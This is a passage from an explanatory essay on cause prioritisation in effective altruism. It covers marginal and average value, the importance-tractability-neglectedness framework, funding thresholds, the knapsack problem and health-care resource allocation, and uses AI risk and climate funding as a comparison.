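# Marginal value and funding thresholds in choosing between causes, with AI risk and climate change as the test case

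## How causes are compared by what a dollar achieves

Cause prioritisation tries to work out which of the world's problems most deserve additional money or work. It compares problems such as malaria, factory farming, housing shortages and nuclear war, whereas a charity evaluator may compare two organisations that both hand out malaria nets. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. The *Cause prioritization* entry on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, points out that governments and philanthropists already spend heavily on doing good, and that how they direct the money can matter more than the amount.

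Few people do this work under that name, though a finance ministry that divides a budget between hospitals and flood defences faces the same kind of choice. The Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford brought philosophers, economists and psychologists together to work on it from 2018 until July 2025. *Global priorities research*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, also includes some policy think-tanks and parts of economics in the field. Among funders, the clearest example is the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). According to its *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), its staff have looked into hundreds of causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. They begin with background reading and expert interviews, study promising causes further, and open a fund where they find enough opportunities above their bar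 for cost-effectiveness.

Any such comparison needs a common measure of good, such as lives saved, years of healthy life or reduction in the risk of global catastrophe. People disagree about how to convert one measure into another. The examples below use lives saved for simplicity.

### Totals, averages and the next dollar

Suppose that $1 million spent on rural clinics saves 10 lives, $2 million saves 16 and $3 million saves 20. These are three points on a *returns function*, the curve that gives the total good done for each amount spent on a problem. The *marginal value* is the extra good done by one more dollar at the present level of spending, which is the slope of the curve at that point. If the clinics already have $2 million, the marginal value is about 4 lives per million dollars, because the third million raises the total from 16 to 20. The *average value* is the total good divided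 by the total spent, which at $3 million is about 6.7 lives per million dollars.

A donor deciding where to give needs to know the marginal value of a donation, but a problem's track record usually shows the average value. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, gives the example of a field in which 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value and one more person would produce 5. A newcomer who judged the field by its record would expect to produce twice as much as they actually would. The problem that should receive the most money overall can therefore differ from the one that should receive the next dollar, because the first may already have most of the money it needs.

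The clinics show *diminishing returns*, since the first million dollars saves 10 lives, the second 6 and the third 4. Returns are *increasing* when each further dollar does more than the one before it, as when the first million spent on a campaign saves 2 lives, the second 5 and the third 9. The marginal value is then above the average. A *threshold*, or minimum budget, is the total spending needed to produce a large benefit, when spending less achieves little or nothing. A vaccine factory that costs $50 million makes no doses at $49 million and may save 400 lives at $50 million. Benefits are *lumpy* when they arrive in large blocks like this, out of proportion to the last sum spent.

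The results of most spending on large problems are uncertain, so comparisons usually use *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* applies the same rule to whole problems, scoring a 10% chance of a complete solution the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction. The article includes the caveat that a risk-averse person may not value the two equally, but treats the rule as a good approximation.

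### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

No accounts show what the next million dollars would do for global health, let alone for the prevention of nuclear war. The usual response is to split the marginal value into parts that are easier to estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed three criteria around 2013: importance, tractability and neglectedness. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry credits the quantitative version, from late 2014, to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. In that version each criterion is a ratio:

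- Importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in spending
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in spending / extra dollar

Multiplied together, the ratios leave good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value.

Suppose fully solving a problem would save 10,000 lives, with each percentage point solved saving 100. Spending so far is $20 million, and 10% more money would solve one further point, so tractability is 0.1 points per 1% increase in spending. An extra $1 million is a 5% increase, so it would save 100 × 0.1 × 5 = 50 lives. Calculating directly gives the same answer, since 10% more money is $2 million and would save 100 lives, or 50 per million.

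The agreement owes nothing to the numbers chosen. Write V for total good done, X for the share of the problem solved and S for total spending. For small changes, importance is dV/dX, tractability is S × dX/dS and neglectedness is 1/S. The two S terms cancel, and the chain rule turns what remains into dV/dS, the slope of the returns function:

dV/dX × (S × dX/dS) × 1/S = dV/dS

This is an identity. It holds for a curve of any shape, wherever the three ratios have a value, and for that reason it cannot show that less-funded problems offer more per dollar. Neglectedness does fall as spending rises, by definition. Whether the marginal value falls with it depends on what tractability does in the meantime. Suppose spending on the same problem doubles from $20 million to $40 million, so that an extra $1 million is now a 2.5% increase. Three different curves, all identical at $20 million, give three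 different results:

| Shape of the returns function | Points solved by 10% more money, at $20m | Lives per extra $1m, at $20m | Points solved by 10% more money, at $40m | Lives per extra $1m, at $40m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (logarithmic) | 1 | 50 | 1 | 25 |
| Constant (linear) | 1 | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| Increasing (share solved grows with the square of spending) | 1 | 50 | 4 | 100 |

Neglectedness halves in every row, but the next million loses value only in the first. There, each equal percentage increase in spending solves the same share of the whole problem, so tractability stays constant and the value of the next million halves along with neglectedness. On the linear curve, tractability rises just enough to offset the fall in neglectedness. On the increasing curve, it rises by more than that, so the next million achieves more on the more crowded problem.

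MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) argue formally in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* that low existing spending on a problem counts in favour of more work only if returns diminish. They also argue that the standard definition of tractability is most natural when returns are logarithmic. If returns are linear, the definition has the odd result that a problem becomes more "tractable" merely because people have spent more on it.

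An alternative method starts from the total spending needed to solve a problem, here called its *difficulty*, or D. Dividing the whole solution by D gives the average progress per dollar. Multiplying that average by a second factor, *leverage*, gives the progress bought by the next dollar. If solving a problem takes $200 million, the average is half a percentage point per million; if the next million would solve a full point, leverage is 2. Leverage is always 1 if progress rises linearly with spending, and it falls as spending grows if returns diminish. The method doesn't assume any particular relationship between spending and progress, but it does require an estimate of D, which nobody has for many problems.

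Critics have challenged the three ratios more directly. The post *Against neglectedness* notes that the middle terms cancel, so only the good done and the extra dollar affect the answer. It adds that the ratios break down for a problem on which nobody has spent anything, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. Both points are correct, but the first is less damaging than it sounds, because people can often say roughly what a full solution would be worth and how much money a problem receives, when they could only guess at the effect of an extra $1,000. The second concerns an edge case, which can be avoided by assuming a small positive amount of existing spending.

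Tractability is the ratio practitioners trust least, yet it is the only one that contains information about the shape of the curve at the present level of spending. 80,000 Hours describes it as typically the hardest of the three to score, because it involves predicting the future, while the others mostly involve measuring the present. Coefficient Giving now gives it somewhat less weight than in its early years, having found that causes that look hopeless in year two can become tractable by year five.

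Neglectedness, by contrast, is easy to look up and varies enormously. 80,000 Hours compares about $300 billion a year spent on global health with less than $100 million spent on factory farming work. Because the gaps are so wide, it scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. Anyone who raises a problem's neglectedness score because it has little funding, without changing its tractability score, is implicitly assuming logarithmic returns.

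In an example from Coefficient Giving, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times the research money, more than $80 billion a year against $800 million. Tuberculosis therefore gets about a twelfth as much research funding per death. That is a reason to look closely at tuberculosis, but it is a reason to expect more from the next dollar there only if we also assume that returns to research on the two diseases follow similar curves that flatten as funding grows. 80,000 Hours regards diminishing returns as the norm across whole problems, though others dispute how far that holds.

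### A problem that gains nothing from the next million

A hypothetical aqueduct would bring clean water to a dry region and save 100,000 lives. It would cost $10 billion and carry no water until the last section was in place. Donors have given $1 billion so far. Donors could instead fund a health programme that saves 5 lives per million dollars at any scale.

At $10 billion, the aqueduct is worth building because it would save 10 lives per million dollars, twice as many as the health programme. The first billion has already been spent, so the remaining $9 billion would save about 11 lives per million. But the next $1 million would pay for only a short stretch of pipe, which saves nobody by itself. A donor with $1 million who compares marginal values correctly calculates that the donation would save no lives through the aqueduct and 5 through the health programme, and gives to the health programme.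 If 9,000 donors do this one after another, they save 45,000 lives, but the same money would have completed the aqueduct and saved 100,000.

Ignoring marginal value is no safer. If donors fund the aqueduct because its average value is high, but the money runs out at $6 billion, they will have saved nobody.

The three-factor framework does not remove the difficulty. The aqueduct's importance is high, but a 10% increase in spending solves none of the problem, so tractability is zero and so is the product of the factors. That is the correct marginal value, but it does not help the 9,000 donors. In practice, 80,000 Hours estimates tractability more coarsely, as the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. By this measure, the aqueduct's tractability is zero at $1 billion. At $5 billion it is as high as possible, because doubling the money finishes the job, although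 the next $1 million still delivers no water. The two measures lead to roughly the same advice when returns follow a smooth curve, but they can lead to opposite advice near a threshold.

Engineers can estimate the cost of an aqueduct, but the cost of solving many problems is unknown. When it is, funders can't tell from a long run of spending with no visible result whether the threshold is one grant away or far out of reach.

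AI risk (the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe) and climate change are a useful test case because their funding differs so much. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) estimates that public and private climate investment together exceeded $2 trillion in 2024, while the grantmakers in the *ai safety funder bulletin* gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025. If returns diminish in the same way for both, that gap strongly favours spending the next dollar on AI risk. A threshold in either problem could strengthen or overturn that conclusion.

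## Why the next dollar can be worth more or less than the average dollar

The average value of spending on a problem rises when the next dollar does more good than the average dollar so far, and falls when it does less. Similarly, a student's average mark rises only when the newest mark is above the average of the earlier ones. For the rural clinics, the average fell from 8 lives per million dollars to 6.7 because the third million saved only 4.

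The general proof takes one line of calculus. With V again standing for total good done and S for total spending, the average value is V/S. For any smooth returns function, the average changes at the rate

d(V/S)/dS = (dV/dS − V/S) / S

The bracket is the marginal value minus the average value, and S is positive, so the average rises when the marginal value is above it, falls when the marginal value is below it, and is level when the two are equal. On a graph, the average value is the slope of a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve, and it rises wherever the curve is steeper than that line.

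The proof does not assume increasing returns. The average can rise while the marginal value stays constant or even falls. A charity whose average results improve every year may therefore already be past the point where each dollar does more than the one before.

### Three curves

When returns diminish, the next dollar does less good than the average dollar. Suppose the number of lives a programme saves is 20 times the square root of its spending in millions of dollars. It then saves 20 lives for $1 million, 40 for $4 million and 60 for $9 million. At $4 million, the average is 10 lives per million dollars and the marginal value is 5. At $9 million, the average is 6.7 and the marginal value is 3.3. On this curve, the marginal value is always half the average.

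In practice, the average dollar can achieve about twice as much as the last one. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that it estimated to be at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, a fixed yardstick, but the money it granted averaged about 16 times the benchmark. The threshold is a fair guide to what the last dollars achieved, because GiveWell sets it where it expects to fund everything above it. In 2026, with more money coming in, GiveWell lowered the threshold to 6 times, which it estimated might lead to around $90 million in additional grants.

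The second curve has a fixed start-up cost followed by steady returns. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, give the example of a water treatment plant, which provides no sanitation until it is built and then provides the same amount each day it runs. Suppose the plant costs $20 million to build, and each $1 million of running costs saves 10 lives. After $40 million of total spending it has saved 200 lives, an average of 5 per million. The average rises to 8 after $100 million and 9 after $200 million, as the building cost is spread over more days of operation. It never reaches the marginal value of 10 lives per million, so once the plant is open, the average understates what the next dollar will achieve.

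Côté and Steuwer criticise "myopic marginalism", their term for using past returns to predict what the next dollar will do. The crude version divides a charity's total benefits by its total costs, which overestimates the value of the next dollar for the square-root programme and underestimates it for the plant. A better version divides the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs. This works for both, except on the day the plant opens, when the latest dollars have saved nobody but the next ones will save 10 lives per million.

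The third curve is S-shaped, with returns that increase at first and diminish later. Imagine a new vaccination service. The early money goes mostly on cold stores and training, then the service reaches the towns, and finally it pays more and more to reach remote villages. Let the lives saved be 0.6S² − 0.01S³, with S in millions of dollars, up to $40 million:

| Total spending | Lives saved | Average value (lives per $1m) | Marginal value (lives per $1m) |
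|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 50 | 5 | 9 |
| $20m | 160 | 8 | 12 |
| $30m | 270 | 9 | 9 |
| $40m | 320 | 8 | 0 |

The marginal value rises until spending reaches $20 million, where it peaks at 12 lives per million dollars. It then falls, but the average keeps rising until $30 million because the marginal value is still above it. At $30 million, the average peaks at 9 and equals the marginal value. The average is 8 at both $20 million and $40 million, but the next dollar is worth the most at $20 million and nothing at $40 million, so the average alone doesn't show the value of more funding.

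The peak matters most to a funder who could set up the same service in many similar regions. With $120 million, four services of $30 million each would save 1,080 lives, whereas three of $40 million or six of $20 million would save 960. A funder with only one region to serve should keep spending past the peak for as long as the next million does more there than elsewhere. If the alternative saves 5 lives per million, the funder should stop at about $35 million.

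The shape of the curve also affects whether to spread money or concentrate it. Two square-root programmes with $4 million each save 80 lives between them, but one programme with all $8 million saves only 57. For the vaccination services it is the other way round: two with $10 million each save 100 lives, and one with $20 million saves 160. Increasing returns can even justify a bad bet. A donor with $10 million could save 50 lives by funding a service directly. By first staking the money on a one-in-three chance of doubling it, the donor would save about 53 lives on average, despite losing a third of the money on average. (Donor lotteries, in which many donors pool their money and one winner directs it, rely on a fairer version of this gamble.)

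How much a charity can achieve with extra money depends on how long it has to adjust and whether it expects the money. If its staff is fixed for the next few months, extra money soon brings diminishing returns, but with time to hire, the charity may nearly double its results on a doubled budget. A small surprise donation will probably pay for the best item the charity had left out of its budget, whereas a large sum promised in advance can pay for a new team or a riskier plan.

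Basnak, a grantmaker who funds small organisations that raise money for effective charities, notes that when such an organisation grows from two staff to four, one of the new hires might advise very wealthy donors whom it could not reach before. Basnak also doubts that charities always pay for their most valuable work first, since lean ones often underspend on marketing because its payoff is uncertain and the expense is hard to justify. Basnak's team assesses grantees mostly by their average cost-effectiveness. This is more defensible for a funder who provides 70% to 100% of a grantee's budget, because that funder is deciding whether to pay for nearly all of the grantee's work rather than a small addition to it.

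### Do whole problems have diminishing returns?

The main argument for diminishing returns is that a problem such as malaria contains many programmes, and funders can choose the best ones first. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt's comparison with prospecting for gold, in which the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground and later ones have to dig. Cotton-Barratt's example is mass vaccination, which was probably among the best things to fund until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it and left less cost-effective options for others. The argument works even if no single programme has diminishing returns. Suppose three programmes save 20, 10 and 5 lives per million dollars, and each can absorb $50 million at a constant rate. If funders start with the best, the marginal value falls from 20 to 10 lives per million dollars after the first $50 million,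 and to 5 after the second.

Very good opportunities must run out eventually. It may be possible to save a life for $100 in special circumstances, but trillions of dollars could not all be spent at that rate, since $1 trillion would save 10 billion people, more than are alive. Similarly, no amount of money can reduce the probability of human extinction below zero. These limits do not show whether very good opportunities have begun to run out at the present level of spending.

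The empirical evidence is more open to dispute, and research is the best-known case. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and researchers have found similar patterns in other fields. But a chip now holds roughly a million times as many transistors, so each doubling adds far more of them. Measured in transistors added, each researcher achieves over 50,000 times as much per year. Counting doublings is right if the benefit depends on proportional improvement, as it may for computing speed, but wrong for a donor who cares about how many lives a new treatment saves. Neither measure isolates what more money would have achieved at any one time, because today's engineers build on 50 years of earlier work.

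The evidence from politics has a similar weakness. Studies have found that lobbying works better on issues that get little public attention. Some studies of campaign finance have found that advertising has no causal effect on who wins general elections, while others have found an effect in primaries and local races. We would expect these results if money and attention had already saturated the most prominent contests. But the studies compare different issues and elections, so they don't show whether a second dollar spent on the same obscure bill would do less than the first. Voters in general elections may also be harder to persuade at any level of spending.

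Diminishing returns are a less safe assumption for charities than for firms. In a competitive market, a firm whose costs per unit fall as it grows can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals. It will keep growing until growth no longer lowers those costs, so economists expect most competitive firms to have constant or diminishing returns. (Natural monopolies are the exception.) A large malaria charity with well-informed donors might be able to do something similar by borrowing to expand and then advertising a lower cost per life saved. A climate research institute would find this harder, because it would first have to discover that its returns were increasing and then convince donors, who may not base their giving on returns. Charities and whole fields can therefore remain too small for a long time.

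Some work also has increasing returns. Discovering which health charities are best is expensive the first time, but later donors can reuse the answer. If everyone knew how each legislator would vote on a bill, winning over more of them would achieve nothing until the bill had a majority. Broi argues that efforts to change large institutions often need a critical mass, and that funders who always choose the easiest gains may never consider them. Côté and Steuwer give the example of footbinding in China, which lasted about a thousand years but ended within a generation once a large enough minority had abandoned it.

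But Broi adds that funders rarely know where the critical mass lies, so they have to consider how each dollar changes the probability of success. That probability may well rise by less and less as spending grows. For example, a donation to a well-funded presidential campaign is more likely to raise its chance of winning slightly than to have no effect until donations reach some known total.

Diminishing returns are a reasonable default assumption for a large problem with many separate programmes and experienced funders. The assumption is much weaker for a young field that is still paying its start-up costs, or for a problem whose solution depends on one political decision.

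### When low funding is a bad sign

Even if returns diminish on every problem, the next dollar does not necessarily do more good on a problem that has less money. It would tend to do more good there if funders allocated money at random. But funders try to choose well, and a problem may have little money because the people who looked into it found little worth funding.

In the extreme case, all donors share your values, know the same facts and send each dollar where it will do the most good. Suppose they have $40 million to divide between problems A and B, both with logarithmic returns. The marginal value of A, in lives saved per million dollars, is 300 divided by the millions spent on it, and that of B is 100 divided by the millions spent on it. The donors will give $30 million to A and $10 million to B, because under any other split they could do more good by moving money from one problem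 to the other. The next dollar then does equal good in either problem, at a rate of 10 lives per million dollars, even though B has a third of A's funding.

On a third problem, C, even the first million would save only 6 lives. C receives no money, so it is the most neglected of the three, but it is also the worst place to give. Among the problems that do receive money, neglectedness is unrelated to marginal value. When C is included, more neglected problems tend to have lower marginal value, which is the reverse of the usual relationship.

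Accounting for importance and tractability helps only if you can judge them as well as the other funders can. A newcomer who cannot tell A and B apart might guess 200 for both, instead of 300 and 100. They would then expect 20 lives per million from B and about 7 from A. B looks better to them because the earlier donors knew it had less potential and gave it less money.

Some large funders try to equalise marginal values. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Its most important reason, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), was to bring the two organisations' funding bars, the lowest cost-effectiveness each will accept, closer together. Coefficient Giving had halved its bar for global health to what it estimates is about 4.5 times GiveWell's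 benchmark, while GiveWell's bar was 6 times that benchmark. Moving a dollar from Coefficient Giving's weakest grants to GiveWell's weakest would therefore do about a third more good. Coefficient Giving also thinks that GiveWell's returns curve is flatter than its own, so the amount it gives through GiveWell is more sensitive to where it sets the bar.

The balance between the two depends on converting units, which is difficult. In an earlier review, Coefficient Giving revised its method and found that GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% more favourable. If two funders that work closely together can be wrong by that much, donors comparing malaria with nuclear war should not expect the marginal values to be equal, or expect to be able to tell if they were.

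Most funders care what they fund but have imperfect information, so their allocation usually falls between random and the extreme case. Neglectedness is therefore some evidence of high marginal value, but weaker evidence than diminishing returns alone would suggest. The reason a problem has so little money also matters. If most funders care little about farm animals, a donor who cares a great deal about them has good reason to expect strong opportunities, because the gap reflects a difference in values rather than something the other funders know. One rule of thumb is that someone who cares about a result 10 times as much as society does should expect spending on it to be 10 times as effective by their own standards, other things equal. This argument for neglected causes relies less on diminishing returns.

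### The hidden zero

So far the argument has assumed that a donated dollar adds a dollar to what a charity spends. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, question this by splitting the marginal value of a donation into three factors:

good per dollar donated = good per unit of activity × activity per dollar of budget × budget per dollar donated

Suppose a charity saves one life for every 1,000 nets it hands out, and each net costs $5. If a $5,000 donation raises the charity's budget by $5,000, it saves one life. But if a foundation has promised to cover whatever the charity still needs at the end of the year, the foundation will give $5,000 less and the budget will stay the same. The last factor is then zero, and so is the whole product, although the charity's average results are unchanged. Donors can easily miss this, because a charity's record of costs and lives saved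 covers only the first two factors.

The second factor can also be smaller than it looks. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a grant made in August 2026 that will pay for about 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell estimates that 46 million of them would not otherwise have reached anyone. The grant costs $3 for each net it funds, but $6 for each additional net distributed. GiveWell accounted for this difference, but a donor who counted every funded net as additional would have overstated the effect by a factor of two.

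Budolfson and Spears argue that an additional donation to the most highly rated global health charities may often have zero marginal value, because billionaires and large foundations will make up any shortfall. In that case, small donors may mainly be saving rich people money. *Should effective altruists advise middle class small donors*, a post on the EA Forum, describes how large donors often wait until late in a fundraising round and then fill the remaining gap, so earlier donations reduce the amount they need to give.

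The same post points out, however, that a large donor will often spend the money it saves on its next-best option. *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* uses this to argue that small donors can roughly match the cost-effectiveness of large ones. The value of the small donation is then the marginal value of the large donor's spending, not the average value of the charity that receives the donation. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, puts the Congo nets at roughly 16 times GiveWell's benchmark, but estimates that a donation that frees GiveWell's money for other grants would currently achieve about 6 times the benchmark.

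This reply depends on what the large donor does with the money it saves. If all funders had equalised their marginal values, it would hardly matter who funded what. If the large donor spends the money on projects that the small donor considers useless, the small donation achieves nothing by the small donor's standards, and if those projects are harmful, it does harm. If the large donor keeps the money, the small donation still has zero value. Donors to a charity without a wealthy backer have less reason to worry about this.

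## When a problem has a known minimum budget

Suppose a funder knows exactly what two projects would achieve. Project A is a health programme that yields 3 units of good per $1 million for the first $4 million and 1 unit per $1 million after that. Project B is a bridge that yields 40 units once spending on it reaches $8 million, and nothing below that. A funder who gives each dollar to the project with the highest marginal value will never give anything to B, because the first dollar spent on a bridge achieves nothing. The cost of this policy depends on the size of the budget:

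| Budget | Total from following marginal value | Best plan | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | 12 | All on A | 12 |
| $7m | 15 | All on A | 15 |
| $8m | 16 | All on B | 40 |
| $10m | 18 | $8m on B, $2m on A | 46 |
| $12m | 20 | $8m on B, $4m on A | 52 |

With $7 million, the policy is right. A finished bridge would yield 5 units per million on average, more than A ever does, but the funder can't afford to finish it, so any money put into it would achieve nothing. With $8 million, the same policy yields 24 fewer units than funding the bridge. The best plan gives A all of the money at $7 million and none of it at $8 million, so no fixed ranking of A and B is right for both budgets.

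To a funder who has $7 million, another $1 million is worth 25 units, even though A's next million is worth only 1 unit and B's first million is worth nothing. The funder therefore has a strong reason to look for the extra money or wait for it. If it will arrive next year, saving the $7 million and then building the bridge yields 40 units, while spending on A as the money comes in yields 16.

The policy fails because comparing marginal values only tests small changes. With $10 million on A, the total is 18 units. Moving $1 million to B lowers the total to 17, and moving $7 million lowers it to 9, but moving $8 million raises it to 46. This could not happen if returns diminished on both projects, because each further dollar moved would lose more good at A and gain less at B than the one before. If the first dollar was not worth moving, no larger sum would be. Following marginal value therefore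 leads to the best allocation when returns diminish on every project, but not reliably when one project has a threshold.

### Comparing whole increments

A better rule is to compare sums that are large enough to achieve something. For each project, the funder works out the most good per dollar that any affordable sum could do there, pays for the increment with the highest figure, and repeats the process with the money left over. If S is what a project has already received and x is the extra sum, the figure is the highest value of

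(V(S + x) − V(S)) / x

for any x within the budget. For a project with a single threshold, the best x is whatever it still costs to finish, so the figure is the benefit of completion divided by the remaining cost of completion.

With $10 million, B yields 40/8 = 5 units per million dollars and A yields 3, so the funder builds the bridge and spends the last $2 million on A. With $7 million, the funder can't achieve anything at B, so all the money goes to A. Each plan is the best available for its budget. When returns diminish, the smallest increment always has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and the rule reduces to comparing marginal values. For the S-shaped vaccination service described earlier, the best increment when starting with no funding is $30 million, which saves 9 lives per million dollars.

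Only a project's remaining cost counts, because nobody can recover what earlier funders spent. Suppose a second bridge costs $16 million and also yields 40 units. At 2.5 units per million dollars, it is a worse use of money than the first $4 million of A. But if an earlier funder has already spent $6 million on it, finishing it yields 4 units per million, so a funder with $10 million should finish it, even though nobody should have started it.

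The rule has limits even when all the costs and benefits are certain. It assigns no value to funding part of a threshold, so it doesn't help the donor with $1 million who is considering the aqueduct. It also assumes that projects are independent, whereas a bridge may be worth more if there is a clinic on the other side. And because it is applied one increment at a time, it can leave money unspent. Suppose a funder with $10 million can build a reservoir that costs $6 million and saves 36 lives, or clinics that cost $5 million and save 25 lives each. The reservoir has the better ratio, 6 lives per million against 5, but building it leaves $4 million, which is too little for a clinic. The funder would then save 36 lives, while two clinics would have saved 50.

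### The knapsack problem

Choosing among all-or-nothing projects with a fixed budget is a version of the *knapsack problem*, a heavily studied problem in optimisation. Martello and Toth, in *0-1 Knapsack problem*, define it using a set of items, each with a profit and a weight, and a knapsack with limited capacity. The task is to choose items that fit in the knapsack and have the highest possible total profit. For a funder, the profit is the good a project does, the weight is its cost, and the capacity is the budget.

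Each project is either funded or not, so 30 projects allow more than a billion combinations. The problem is also NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Funders can still often solve it quickly, because one standard method takes about as many steps as the number of projects times the number of units in the budget. For 50 projects and a budget of $100 million, counted in units of $10,000, that is about 500,000 steps, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Finding out what the projects would cost and achieve is much harder.

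Most funders rank projects by benefit per dollar and work down the list until the money runs out, rather than searching through combinations. The benefit they can lose by doing so has a simple limit. Suppose the funder choosing between the reservoir and the clinics could buy any fraction of a project and get the same fraction of its benefit. Ranking would then give the best possible result, because moving a dollar to a project with a lower ratio could only reduce the total benefit. The funder would build the reservoir and four-fifths of a clinic, saving 36 + 20 = 56 lives.

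A funder who could buy fractions of projects could save at most 56 lives. That funder could also choose any all-or-nothing plan, so no such plan can save more than 56. Ranking saves 36 lives when projects can't be split, so it can't fall short of the best all-or-nothing plan by more than 20, and the actual shortfall is 14. The loss from ranking is always less than the full benefit of the first project that does not fit, which here is 25 lives.

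That limit still allows a large loss if the project that doesn't fit is enormous. Chekuri's *Approximation Algorithms* gives a two-item example that, in a funder's terms, could be a $1 million project worth 2 units and a $100 million project worth 100. With $100 million to spend, a funder who ranks by ratio pays for the small project first and can't afford the large one, so they get 2 units instead of 100. The funder can prevent losses on this scale by comparing the total value of the ranked list with the value of the most valuable single project they could afford, and choosing the better of the two. The list and the first project that doesn't fit are together worth at least as much as the best plan, so the better option must be worth at least half as much as that plan.

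Chekuri also proves that if no project costs more than a given share of the budget, ranking loses at most that share of the best possible total. If every project costs at most 5% of the budget, for example, ranking achieves at least 95% of what is possible. A $50 million vaccine factory takes up only 1% of a health ministry's $5 billion budget, so the ministry can mostly rank its options by ratio. A small foundation with $100 million would spend half its budget on the same factory, so it should compare complete plans.

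A programme that can use any amount of money reduces the loss further. If project A is also available, the funder who has built the reservoir can spend the remaining $4 million there at 3 units per million. Counting each unit as one life, the total rises from 36 to 48, which is 2 fewer than the two clinics would save. Malaria nets play a similar role for some donors, because a smaller sum buys fewer nets rather than none. This was true even of GiveWell's very large grant for nets in the Congo.

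### Indivisible programmes in health care

Health economists have argued about lumps for decades, because health services often rank treatments by cost per unit of health. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical ratios and efficient allocation*, set out the mathematics behind this kind of ranking. Their example has a budget of 70 and five projects, shown here in order of benefit per unit of cost:

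| Project | Benefit | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |

The agency pays for projects 4 and 3 and spends the remaining 20 units of budget on two-thirds of project 2, for a total benefit of 40 + 100 + 40 = 180. The ratio at which the money runs out, here 2.0, is the *critical ratio*. The agency funds every project above this ratio in full and none below it. The critical ratio is also the value of one more unit of budget, since the agency would spend that unit on more of project 2.

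Weinstein and Zeckhauser avoid the problem of indivisible projects by assuming that the agency can fund any fraction of a project and receive the same fraction of its benefit. If projects are all or nothing, the best total benefit falls to 160. The agency can reach it by funding projects 3 and 2, or by working down the ranking, skipping project 2 because it doesn't fit the remaining budget, and continuing to project 1. The critical ratio then no longer gives the value of more money, because raising the budget from 70 to 79 adds no benefit and the next unit adds 40.

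Birch and Donaldson (1987), in *Cost-benefit analysis*, argue that benefit-cost ratios are unsuitable for choosing between indivisible health projects under a fixed budget. One of their objections is that the ratios depend on how the analyst specifies them. For example, a project that costs $10 million, brings benefits worth $20 million and saves a hospital $5 million has a ratio of 2.5 if the analyst adds the saving to the benefits, but 4 if the analyst subtracts it from the costs. In *Cost-effectiveness ratios* (1994), Birch and Gafni extend the criticism to "league tables", which rank treatments from many different studies. They argue that such a table doesn't contain enough information to show whether adopting a programme would make a health service more efficient. A direct test would be to compare the health gained from the new programme with the health lost from whatever the service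 would have to stop doing to pay for it.

Defenders of cost-effectiveness analysis have replied that much of this criticism depends on misusing the ratios. For example, they say an analyst should first drop any option that costs more and achieves less than another, and should distinguish alternative treatments for the same patients from programmes that a service could fund together. They accept the point about indivisible programmes, but say it was already well known. It is still unclear how much that point matters in practice.

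*Mathematical programming for the optimal allocation of health care resources* (Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues, 2005) estimates how much benefit is lost when a treatment must be funded for a whole group of patients or not at all. It uses data from appraisals for the British health service and measures benefit in QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, where one QALY is a year of life in full health). The most efficient plan gave the better treatment to only some of the patients in certain groups, which many people would consider unfair. The researchers then required the service to treat everyone in a group alike, which makes the decision for that group all or nothing. Under a budget spread evenly over 15 years, this requirement reduced the total benefit by 520 QALYs when applied to the large group of people with type 1 diabetes, and by 19 when applied to the small group of people under 60 with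 non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

The result is in the direction we would expect from the knapsack argument. The service could no longer buy the better treatment for only part of the diabetes group, so all of those patients received the less effective one, and the money went to other patients at a lower return. Making every group indivisible caused no greater loss than making only the diabetes group indivisible, so that one large group accounted for the whole loss.

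### Tipping points and past results

In all these examples, the funder knows how much each project costs to complete. Côté and Steuwer argue that some of the most valuable charitable work has thresholds that nobody can locate, and that the usual methods of choosing charities fail for such work. They agree that donors should care about cost-effectiveness and that some charities do far more good than others. But they object to myopic marginalism, because past returns reliably predict future ones only if benefits vary smoothly with the scale of the work.

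Their first example is a farmer, Mnemosyne, who wants to clear a heavy rock from her field. She can't move it alone, but she can with the help of her wife, Scathach. The first worker adds nothing and the second adds one moved rock, though both work equally hard. If Mnemosyne had many rocks and judged the next worker by the first one's results, she would never hire anybody. She should instead compare teams of different sizes. If each worker costs $100 and clearing a rock is worth $500, a team of two is worth hiring.

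Côté and Steuwer's argument is stronger for harmful social norms, such as footbinding and female genital mutilation. A family may follow such a practice because its daughters would otherwise struggle to marry, even though every family would be better off if they all stopped. The penalty for refusing shrinks as more families refuse, and once it is smaller than the harm of the practice, the remaining families stop too.

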